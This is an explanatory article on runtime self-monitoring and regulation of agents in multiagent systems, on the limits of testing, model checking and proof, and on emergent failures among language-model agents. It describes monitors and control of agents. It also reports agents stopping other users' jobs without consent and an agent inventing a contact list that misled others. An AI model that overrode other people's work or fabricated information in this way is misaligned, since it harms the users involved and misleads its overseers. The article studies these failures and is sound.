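# Runtime self-monitoring and self-regulation in multiagent systems

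## Multiagent systems and the idea of agents that check themselves

Runtime self-monitoring and self-regulation is an approach to the safety of multiagent systems, in which several programs or machines make their own decisions and affect one another. Each agent has a component that monitors its behaviour while the system is running, compares it with a written set of laws, and triggers a correction when the agent breaks one. The approach comes from France, where Caroline Chopinaud, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni and Patrick Taillibert described it in *Dynamic Self-control of Autonomous Agents*, a 2005 workshop paper published in 2006. They wanted to use multiagent systems where a failure would have serious consequences, and they did not believe that checks before deployment could rule one out.

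### Agents and the systems they form

An agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats the cycle. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation all fit this definition. Their study is about language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions. The software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running code or sending a message, and returns the results to the model as new input.

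Chopinaud and colleagues define autonomy as an agent's ability to make decisions without the help of another entity. A programmer working on one agent therefore cannot predict with certainty what the other agents will do, and must write the program to allow for this uncertainty.

A multiagent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. One agent can affect another by sending a message, changing a shared file, or occupying a passage wide enough for only one robot at a time. The agents can have the same design. Reid and colleagues count each running copy of a program as a separate agent, because each copy has its own context. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes automated warehouses as an established and tightly controlled example. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, it was still unusual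 to connect language-model agents deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, which start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

Groups of agents can do things that none of their members does alone. The general name for this is emergence, and it is often welcome: ants forage efficiently as a colony although each ant responds only to what is near it. Bubbles and crashes in financial markets are emergent too. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a compact definition. Let F be a specification, meaning a yes-or-no test of whether behaviour is acceptable. Let π₁ to πₙ be the policies of the individual agents (a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions), and let π be the behaviour of all of them together. The system has an emergent property when

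F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

where ∧ stands for "and". In words, the verdict on the group differs from what one would get by examining the agents separately and combining the answers. The inequality can hold in either direction, but the worrying case is the one where every agent passes and the group fails.

"Undesirable emergent behaviour" is harmful system behaviour that arises from interaction between agents and is not visible in any agent alone. According to Altmann and colleagues, the damage can range from minor defects to catastrophic failure. The problem matters more because developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues observe.

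How worrying this is depends on where the system runs. A critical application is one whose failure can kill people, disrupt essential services or lose very large sums of money, such as a pacemaker, a cockpit display or the control room of a nuclear plant. In *Contrôle dynamique d'agents autonomes*, a short French summary of the project, Chopinaud names embedded systems (computers inside a larger device) and real-time systems (where an answer that comes too late counts as a failure). She explains that dividing the work among several autonomous agents promised to make these applications less complex to design. However, it would also make it harder for the designers to trust the result.

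### What developers can check beforehand

Developers validate a system before deployment to establish that it behaves properly. Their main tools are testing, model checking and proof. Two of these are easiest to explain in terms of traces. A trace is the time-ordered record of the events a run has produced so far, such as an agent sending a message or starting a new agent. For a language-model agent, the trace also includes the model's inputs, intermediate reasoning and tool calls.

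Testing means running the system on chosen cases and comparing each outcome with the expected one. Simulation does the same in an artificial environment. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a report by a European network of researchers, call testing by far the most common way to check software and a highly effective way to uncover bugs. Successful tests produce traces in which the real system behaved correctly, but they don't guarantee that it will do so in the next run.

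In model checking, engineers first write a model of the system, a simplified description of its possible states and the steps that lead from one to another. They then write the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". A program called a model checker explores every possible execution of the model to determine whether S ⊨ φ, which means that the formula φ holds on all infinite executions of the model S (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes). If the formula does not hold, the model checker can usually produce an execution that violates it, which is useful for debugging. A successful check covers far more than a test does, including orderings of events that no tester would have thought to try. However, the result applies to the model, and the finished program may behave slightly differently.

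Proof, or deductive verification, can work on the code itself. Engineers state exactly which properties the code must have, then prove that it always has them, using rules of logic that describe the effect of each instruction. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) write in *AlphaProof Code* that a proof "rules out every bug or attack that would violate those properties". Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has recently made them much easier to produce. Chaudhuri and colleagues, at Google, used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

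A theorem of this kind still depends on premises. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that a reader has to take on trust. Proofcraft (2026), a company that proves properties of software, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, on one family of processors. Under a published list of assumptions, the proofs establish that the kernel isolates applications from one another, so an attack on an unimportant application cannot spread to a critical one.

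### The proposal from Thales and LIP6

Chopinaud did her doctoral research at Thales Airborne Systems, part of the French aerospace and defence company, and at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of the university Paris 6. El Fallah Seghrouchni, a professor there, and Taillibert, a research engineer at Thales, supervised the work. It led to several papers in 2005 and 2006, and Chopinaud defended the thesis in July 2007.

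The thesis *Contrôle de l'Emergence de Comportements dans les Systèmes d'Agents Cognitifs Autonomes* (2007) traces distrust of multiagent systems to two sources: system behaviour emerges from the way agents come together, and each agent decides for itself. Chopinaud uses "undesirable behaviours" to mean unexpected behaviours that could make the system fail. The term covers both emergent behaviours and those that a single badly programmed agent produces on its own, and the remedy is meant to catch both.

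It has three steps.

1. Watch. Small probes in each agent's program report events as they happen.
2. Detect. A monitor compares those events with the laws.
3. Regulate. The offending agent, or group of agents, changes its behaviour.

A law is a prohibition or obligation against which a monitor checks behaviour at runtime. A prohibition is violated when a forbidden event occurs, and an obligation is violated when a required event does not. Laws are separate from the program that decides what the agent does, and the monitor checks the agent's behaviour only after it has acted. Chopinaud and colleagues wanted this separation partly because the customer who commissions a system knows which requirements matter most but does not know the code. They wanted the customer to be able to state the laws in ordinary language and leave an expert to translate them into a form from which software can generate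 the checks.

The monitor reads the trace and decides whether a law is violated, satisfied, or not yet known to be either. The third verdict is needed because the system is still running. Bollig points out that the executions of such systems are typically infinite, while a monitor has only the part that has happened so far. Computer scientists call the general technique runtime verification, and most of it does not involve agents. Chopinaud and colleagues' contribution was to put the monitor inside the agent whose behaviour it checks, which makes the agent self-monitoring.

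Regulation is the change of behaviour that follows a verdict, such as blocking an action, replacing it, making a new plan or stopping. Many monitors only raise an alarm. In the French proposal, the monitoring part informs the agent of the violation, and the agent then follows a strategy meant to end the behaviour that broke the law. Chopinaud credits this step to the agents' own ability to reason, although in the same summary the developer supplies the regulation strategies in advance. How much an agent works out for itself therefore depends on the strategies it is given.

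Chopinaud and colleagues built the control into the agents because they considered agents better placed than anyone else to exercise it. Others at the time preferred to control agents from outside. Chopinaud and colleagues contrast their design with one by R. Paes and co-workers, in which a mediator receives every message, applies the laws to it and passes it on. Such a mediator can police the messages agents send each other, but it cannot observe the rest of their behaviour, which probes inside the program can report.

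Chopinaud calls the approach "complémentaire" to classical methods such as testing and proof, which she considers insufficient to guarantee good behaviour under real conditions. Developers still either build the agents to respect the laws or give them a representation of the laws to follow. The runtime check is meant to ensure that the developers did this correctly and that the agents continue to comply once they run alongside others.

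A monitor is also a poor substitute for validation. It gives very precise information about the one execution it examines, but Ahrendt and colleagues describe its coverage as limited. A fault that arises only in rare circumstances may stay hidden until they occur, when people may already depend on the system. Model checking might have found the same fault before the system was deployed. Bollig adds that engineers use analysis in advance to construct monitors, so dropping that analysis would weaken the monitors.

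The same arrangement now appears in software for language-model agents. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) considers an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent collects diagnostic data, saves a checkpoint, applies a fix and sends a report to an outside party. One monitor can require human approval and a recent checkpoint before any fix, while another inspects the report's destination and contents. In the older vocabulary, these checks are laws, and a runtime that withholds the fix until a human approves it is regulating the agent.

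### Three agents and three laws

Chopinaud and colleagues illustrate their laws with a small problem-solving system that has three kinds of agent. Agent A is the user interface and forwards the user's problems to agent B. Agent B manages these problems and can create new C agents. C agents solve the problems that B sends them. The customer sets three laws.

- The rate law: A must not send B more than one message per second. This lets B keep up with the requests, and lets C answer in a reasonable time.
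- The creation law: B must not create a new C while another C is free. Otherwise B might create so many agents that it overloads the application.
- The sequence law: C must receive three messages in a fixed order, with no other message in between. They give the waiting time, an identification and the data of the problem. This checks that the agents keep to the agreed communication protocol.

Suppose A forwards one problem at noon and another 0.4 seconds later. Viewed alone, A is behaving normally, since its job is to forward problems. Any trouble would occur at B and C, where requests could pile up. The rate law lets a monitor detect this risk to the group by checking only the times of A's own messages. In this case, the monitor's verdict is "violated".

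The sequence law likewise concerns the events of one agent. When C has received the waiting time and nothing else, the verdict is "not yet known". If a stray status request arrives next, C has broken the law, even if the identification and the data turn up a moment later. (It seems a little hard on C, which did not send the stray message. The law applies to the receiver all the same.)

The creation law is a cross-agent law, meaning that a monitor can establish a violation only by combining the events of several agents. B's record shows when B creates an agent, and C's record shows whether C is free at that moment. A monitor with only one of these records cannot tell a permitted creation from a forbidden one.

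## What testing and proof before deployment cannot cover

Suppose the developers of the three-agent system want to be certain, before anyone relies on it, that B will never create a new C while another C is free. They can test the program, run a long trial, check a model or write a proof. All of these methods have limits. A few limits follow from arithmetic or from a theorem, so better tools will not remove them. Others are due to cost, and the cost of proof has fallen sharply in 2026.

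### Paths through a single agent

A test covers one run, so how much testing can cover depends on how many different runs are possible. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the possible runs for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. In this common design, the programmer gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a goal, a condition under which it applies, and a list of steps. A step is either an action or a smaller goal, for which the agent picks another plan. If a plan fails, the agent tries another one that applies, and gives up on the goal only when none is left.

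For example, an agent with the goal of getting home can take the train if one is due, cycle if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, or take the bus at any time. If it walks to the station and finds the trains delayed, it drops the train plan and chooses again.

To count the runs, Winikoff and Cranefield assume a regular program in which every goal has *j* plans, every plan has *k* smaller goals, and there are *d* layers of goals. If the agent never tries a second plan, the number of successful paths is

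j^((kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1))

With j = k = 2 and d = 3, this gives 2⁷, or 128. The program contains only 62 actions, and a run without failures executes 13 of them.

If actions can fail and the agent then tries its other plan, a goal with two one-action plans, *a* and *b*, has four successful paths instead of two: *a* works, *b* works, *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. The extra paths multiply with each layer of goals. The number of successful paths rises from 8 to 1,024 with two layers, and from 128 to about 6.33 × 10¹² with three, where there are also 1.82 × 10¹³ paths on which the agent fails to reach its goal. With three plans per goal and three smaller goals per plan, there are more than 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths.

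Real programs are less regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business workflow with 57 goals from the carmaker Daimler. The workflow has 294,912 successful paths without failure handling and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on how many actions one assumes in each plan. For comparison, an ordinary program of 62 statements, with branches but no loops, has at most about 7 billion paths, and most programs of that length have far fewer.

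Removing failure handling would make these agents easier to test but much less dependable. In a program with three plans per goal, three smaller goals per plan and three layers, where each action has a 5% chance of failing, the agent misses its main goal 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it.

These numbers rule out testing every path, but covering every branch can still be feasible. Branch coverage means that each choice in the program goes each possible way at least once. Winikoff, one of the same researchers, later examined how many tests this takes in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017). The program with 62 actions needs 141 tests. Among his four examples, the most any program needs is 10,777, which a test team can manage, even though that program has some 3 × 10¹⁸⁴ successful paths. Switching off failure handling hardly changes the number of tests.

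Branch coverage does not require testing every combination of choices. Suppose an agent has to travel to the office and later return home, each time by train or bicycle. Two tests cover all the branches if the agent takes the train both ways in one and cycles both ways in the other. Neither test would reveal a fault in which the agent takes the train to work and then tries to cycle home, even though its bicycle is still in the garage at home. Agents are especially prone to faults like this because their early actions change the situation in which they act later. For this reason, Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimal requirement and notes that there are arguments for the stricter standard in systems that are sensitive to their history.

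All these counts are for one agent pursuing one goal, with plans that a programmer wrote. Nobody can list a language-model agent's branches in advance, because the model composes its steps as it runs.

### How long a failure-free trial has to be

Developers can also ignore the paths and measure how often the system fails by running it under realistic conditions for a long time and counting the failures. Ideally there are none, but how much would that prove?

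Assume that failures occur independently and at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−rt). To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the developers need a trial so long that a system failing at rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

For a rate of one failure per billion hours (r = 10⁻⁹), the trial takes about 3 billion hours. Running many copies at once divides the time by the number of copies.

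| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The bottom rows are the ones that matter for critical applications. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical systems have traditionally had to meet a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. They calculate that a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over ten hours would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testers with one copy would therefore expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years.

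Programs usually fail less often as programmers remove bugs, so one can try to predict from the debugging record when the failure rate will be low enough. The prediction might be right, but the debugging it depends on would take too long to carry out. Butler and Finelli tried this method on data from six programs. For one of them, the predicted failure rate reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. The best of the six needed 45,000 years.

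Slow systems that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only 1.32 years of testing. This is little help with aircraft, because a digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

The 3/r rule is about as firm as a limit on testing can be, and its assumptions favour the developers. One assumption is that the trial resembles real use. In a multiagent system the other agents are part of the conditions of use, so replacing one of them can make the old trial a poor guide. Strictly speaking, changing the program also means counting test hours from zero again, because the hours already completed belong to a different version. However, the required trial is impractically long only when the tolerable failure rate is very low. If one failure in a thousand hours is acceptable, a few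 months of trials are enough.

### Orderings and states

Model checking covers every execution of a model, not just a sample. But large models are difficult to check, and several agents acting at once make a model grow very quickly.

Take two agents that perform ten steps each. Each agent's own steps come in a fixed order, but the two sequences can mix in any way. There are 20!/(10!)² = 184,756 possible orderings. For three agents the number is

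30!/(10!)³ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹²

There are 30! ways to arrange thirty steps, and dividing by 10! once for each agent removes those in which that agent's steps are out of order.

The number of possible orderings overstates the task, because a model checker explores states, and many orderings pass through the same ones. If the agents never interfere with each other, the state is just how many steps each has completed, from 0 to 10, so three agents have only 11³ = 1,331 states. But ten such agents have almost 26 billion. The number of states also grows when agents write to shared data, because different orderings then leave different data behind.

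Several methods reduce the number of states to check. Partial-order reduction finds steps that do not affect each other. If A is tidying its display while C is calculating, the order makes no difference, so the model checker follows one order and skips the other. Symmetry reduction applies when agents are identical. It treats a state in which the first agent has done two steps and the second has done seven as equivalent to one with the roles swapped. In the example with three agents, this cuts 1,331 states to 286. Symbolic methods store a large set of states as a single formula. Engineers can also simplify the model, for instance by recording only whether a queue is empty, partly filled or full, but the checker may then report violations that cannot occur in the real system.

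These methods save the most when agents are alike and mostly work independently, and less when agents have different histories and constantly use the same files. Winikoff and Cranefield were hopeful about model checking because it does not check cases one at a time, but they wrote in 2014 that it could still handle only quite small agent programs. This is a practical limit, and it is much less strict than the limit on trials.

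### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Some questions about multiagent systems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly answer every instance, however fast the computer.

One such question is whether a law holds however many agents there are. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that this is undecidable in general, even if the system is finite at every size. A bigger system has more memory, so one can design a family of systems in which the version with n agents simulates the first n steps of a given program and violates the law if the program halts within those steps. The law then holds at every size exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

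The general result does not rule out proofs for some special cases. For example, when identical processes pass a single token around a ring, checking rings with a few members shows whether certain properties hold in rings of any size. A developer whose design fits such a pattern can rely on these checks despite the theorem.

Another undecidable question is what a team of agents could achieve. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□ok means that team A has a strategy that keeps the condition "ok" true forever, whatever the other agents do. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, consider agents that observe only part of the state (imperfect information) but remember everything they have observed (perfect recall), which is a fair description of many real agents. Researchers had cited the undecidability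 of this case for years based on unpublished work, and Dima and Ţiplea gave a full proof.

Their proof needs only three agents. It turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game in which agents 1 and 2 form a team and agent 3 chooses between branches. At any given moment, the branches together encode the contents of the machine's tape. Each team member can observe only one signal and must act the same way on branches that look the same to it, which is how information travels from one cell of the tape to the next. The team can stay in "ok" states only by imitating the machine's steps correctly. It can do so for ever exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether the team can stay in "ok" states for ever would also solve the halting problem.

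The theorem concerns whether a suitable strategy exists. Once developers have written finite-state programs for agents 1 and 2, checking whether those programs keep the system in "ok" states is ordinary model checking, which is decidable. The theorem matters more to someone who wants to generate safe agents automatically, or to know what a coalition could do against the rest of the system.

Most work avoids this undecidability by considering agents without memory or by changing the meaning of the formulas. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, keep perfect recall and obtain decidable classes, including systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each observes everything that the agents below it observe. The game of Dima and Ţiplea does not meet this condition, because agents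 1 and 2 each observe something that the other cannot. A chain of command might meet it, but a group of equals with private information generally won't.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers all the paths at once, so neither the number of paths nor the length of a trial limits it. Its weakness is that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in the real world.

Suppose the developers prove that B obeys the creation law. Somewhere in the proof there has to be a premise about how B finds out that a C is free. Say the premise is that C's message arrives immediately. On the real network it takes half a second, and during that time B creates another C. The proof is valid and B's program is exactly the one that the developers analysed, but the law is broken all the same. They could put the delay into the model. Then, however, they would find that they cannot prove the law as the customer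 stated it, because no program can respond to a message it hasn't received. They would have to go back and ask for a law with a grace period. (That conversation may be one of the more useful results of attempting the proof.)

A proof about a particular group also depends on which agents are in it. If the customer later adds a second B, each B may keep track only of the C agents it created. Either B can then create a new C while the other has an idle one. In an open system, where agents from different organisations join and leave during operation, the developers cannot list the members in advance. They can try to prove the law for any agents that might join, but many laws are false when stated that generally, because some possible newcomer would break them.

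An agent that learns from experience changes how it chooses actions, so a property proved before deployment may not hold later. Language-model agents raise a similar problem even when nobody retrains the model, because notes from earlier tasks can change what the agent does next. Their plans also don't exist until they receive a task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such plans. They concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks.

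Developers can avoid some of these premises by choosing what to prove. The seL4 proofs cover isolation between applications and do not assume that those applications behave well or stay the same. The theorem still holds when a learning agent runs inside an isolated compartment, so changes in the agents do not by themselves rule out proof. But isolation only concerns what can cross the compartment's boundary. Agents that work together have to exchange messages, and they can do harm through messages that the system allows.

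### What cheap proofs change

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make it much cheaper to prove code correct. A language model can write nonsense, but nobody needs to trust it, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He added that he would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code.

Within a year Anthropic had shown that this works on a large scale. In a project with the company Theorem, its AI model Claude turned fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. They establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a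 failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have covered them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Cost is no longer a general reason to leave important code unproved. The proofs cover the compiled programs, so users don't need to trust the compiler. The 3/r rule no longer matters for a property that has been proved, provided the proof's premises hold.

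Anthropic's theorems still apply only to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some targets that it could not prove. Some of these restrictions look temporary. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. The restriction to one thread matters more here because it excludes the interleavings that make multiagent systems difficult. Established methods exist for reasoning about concurrent programs, so further work may remove this restriction too. A capable prover may well settle the case at hand, even though undecidability rules out an algorithm that settles every case.

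Even when proofs are easy to produce, developers still have to choose the right theorem to prove. A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such faults, which break rules that developers never wrote down and rarely cause the failures that automated tools can detect. If B creates too many agents, for example, the system may not crash. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Its plan succeeds, and only someone who has stated what the junction is for can call the behaviour incorrect.

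Stating precisely what to prove is hard, and language models have so far been unreliable at it. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This is only one benchmark, and newer models may do much better. But such errors are serious because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

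Faster proof also does not close the gap between the model and the world. A theorem about B does not make the network faster or stop the customer from adding another agent. Faster proof does help when the program changes. If a proof takes days instead of years, developers can redo it for every release, and perhaps for every update of a learning agent. A language-model agent could even submit each new plan to a checker before carrying it out, but that would be a runtime check, because the system would already be in use.

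## How agents that each follow their rules can fail together

The three-agent system attracts more users, so the customer adds a second A. Each A sends B one message per second, the most that the rate law allows. B now receives two messages per second but can handle only 1.5, so its backlog grows by 30 messages a minute. After ten minutes, 300 messages are waiting, and anyone who submits a problem at that point waits 200 seconds before B starts on it.

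No agent has broken a law. Both A agents keep to their limit, B creates no unnecessary C, and every C receives its three messages in the right order. A monitor inside each agent would detect no violation while the queue grew. The customer wrote the rate law so that B could keep up, and it worked when there was only one A.

The customer could lower the limit to 0.75 messages per second for each A, which keeps the total at or below 1.5. But then a busy A has to hold back even when the other is idle, and adding a third A would let the total exceed 1.5 again. B needs a limit on the total, but neither A can observe the total.

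### A gap between two specifications

Altmann and colleagues explain such failures as a mismatch between what the designer wants from the whole system and what the designer tells each agent to do. Let F\* be the true global specification, for example that users get their answers within a reasonable time. The designer usually can't calculate from F\* how each agent should act. One can simulate what a set of actions leads to, but not work backwards from a desired result to the actions, and each agent often has only local information anyway. So the designer writes a local specification for each agent, F̂₁ to F̂ₙ, and hopes that together they amount to the global one. Emergence is then behaviour that satisfies

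F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ

but violates F\*. In the backlog example, F̂₁ and F̂₂ are the rate limits on the two A agents. There is usually a second approximation too, because programming or training produces agents that meet their local specifications only most of the time. That problem exists for single agents as well.

Altmann and colleagues demonstrate the mismatch in two small grid worlds. In one, two agents start in adjoining rooms, each with a target in the other's room. The researchers prepared each agent alone, as if it came from a different vendor, and each takes the shortest route. Both are equally far from the only doorway, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends. In the other world, two agents collect coins. One of them is equally far from two coins. If it heads for the coin nearer its partner, it arrives too late, follows its partner to the next coin, and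 never collects any. This kind of behaviour appeared in 15 of 20 random coin layouts.

The repairs changed the local specifications. In the doorway world, Altmann and colleagues increased the penalty for crossing some squares, so the two routes to the door differed in length. Planning agents then reached both targets in about 17 steps on average, although neither took the other into account.

They also borrow a classification of emergence from a researcher named Fromm.

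| Type | What produces it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I, simple | Influence in one direction, without feedback | The pressure of a gas |
| II, weak | Simple positive or negative feedback | Foraging ants, market bubbles |
| III, multiple | Many kinds of feedback in an adaptive system | Cooperation in repeated social games |
| IV, strong | Several levels and a vast number of possible states | The origin of life or of culture |

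Types I and II are predictable in principle, while Altmann and colleagues describe type III as unpredictable. The backlog is type I because messages go from A to B, nothing comes back, and the length of the queue can be predicted by multiplication.

They place their own examples in type III, which seems too strong for the doorway example, because anyone who draws both routes on the same map can predict the collision. "Unpredictable" fits better if it means that nobody could predict the result by studying each agent separately. In that sense, some harmful emergent behaviour is surprising only because nobody modelled the agents together.

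Agents that each follow their rules can still fail together when they draw on a shared resource, when their actions feed back on one another, when an error spreads among them, or when choices that are sensible for each agent leave the group worse off. Many real failures combine these causes.

### Shared resources

A team's budget is a shared resource, like B's capacity. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills once a day, and each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task. The credits run out long before the next refill, and every agent's task stalls, even if that agent used very few.

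Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how much harm this kind of failure does. They built 77 scenarios in which several people share something scarce, and compared a team, where each person has their own agent and the agents can message each other, with a single coordinator agent that acts for everyone. One set of scenarios has 4 to 16 researchers who want jobs run overnight on a token budget too small for all of them. Another has programmers whose changes must pass automated tests before a release deadline, and a third has urgent patients who need appointments at a fully booked clinic.

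The table gives the average results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value. The third is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
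| Test machines | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

On the token budget, teams that could not communicate reached only 7% and 2%. Messages helped, then, but left a large gap.

Part of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also used tokens on jobs that never finished.

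The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A law against touching another agent's jobs would protect individual users, but on this evidence it might lower the total value of the work.

Changing a team's roles or instructions can close the gap. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Those teams beat the coordinator with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator. One told agents not to send an urgent patient to any alternative to a same-day appointment. The researchers made these changes after studying what had gone wrong, and the changes differed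 from one setting to the next.

### Feedback

Suppose each A resends a message when B has not replied within a minute. After three minutes in the backlog example, 90 messages are in the queue and the wait reaches one minute. From then on, some of the messages B handles are duplicates. B gets through fewer new problems, so more requests time out and the A agents send more duplicates. The rate law still holds, because resent messages count towards the limit, but a growing share of B's work is useless.

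This is type II emergence with positive feedback, because the response to a delay makes the delay worse. Resending is a good rule for an agent whose messages occasionally get lost, and it does harm only when congestion causes the silence. The Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, is probably the best-known real case of feedback between automated systems. Reid and colleagues point to a similar loop in shared resources, where agents that observe others taking too much may take more themselves before the resource runs out.

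Agents' opinions can also form a feedback loop. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), eleven agents judged whether a news story was true. Seven searched popular outlets, where the false story was widespread, and three checked specialist sources, which carried the correction. They shared their judgements over five rounds, and the eleventh agent summarised the evidence and gave a verdict. In 6 of 10 runs, it judged the false story to be true.

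The researchers gave seven agents misleading sources and three agents good ones, so the majority was wrong by design. They also ran no version without discussion, which makes it hard to tell how much the repeated exchange contributed to the result. The experiment does show that the summarising agent often gave too little weight to better evidence, although nobody had told it to follow the majority.

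### Errors that spread

A mistake by one agent becomes another agent's input. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents each searched for the list for more than eight hours over four days, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

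Huang and colleagues tested whether later agents, including one assigned to check for errors, would catch an earlier agent's mistake. They used a chain of five agents that prepared a medical treatment plan. The second agent recommended the correct plan from clinical guidelines. The third played a senior doctor with strong biases and recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

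The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the last two agents had no information about the doctor's standing. It was wrong in all ten when their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though the same instructions warned that authorities can be mistaken. The checking agent provided little protection because its job was to check procedural matters, such as whether doses were safe, rather than whether the treatment was right.

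Another experiment by Huang and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that testing agents individually can mislead. They gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city whose name several places share. On its own, the model asked what the user meant. They then used the same model in small pipelines, where one agent interpreted the request and others made the bookings or placed the trades. In four scenarios, with three runs each, the first agent never asked. For example, it chose one Springfield, and the other agents booked the trip there. The format probably discouraged questions, because each agent spoke only once and had no instruction to ask any. But an evaluator who tested only the model on its own would have concluded that it handles ambiguity well.

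Having several agents vote on an answer prevents fewer errors than it might seem to, because agents often make the same mistakes. If three agents each erred 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model presumably do so even more often.

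Correct information that arrives too late can do similar damage. Paliskara and colleagues had groups of users order food or book travel through their personal agents, with one user making a special request. In at least 94% of team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But the request was in the model's input at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67% of team runs, because an agent could place the order before its next batch of messages arrived.

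Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a guard that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% when rerun unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Written rules against ordering early also helped, but less. The guard is in effect a law about one agent that software enforces at runtime. It prevented many group failures, so preventing such failures does not always require a law about the whole group.

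### Sensible choices with a bad joint result

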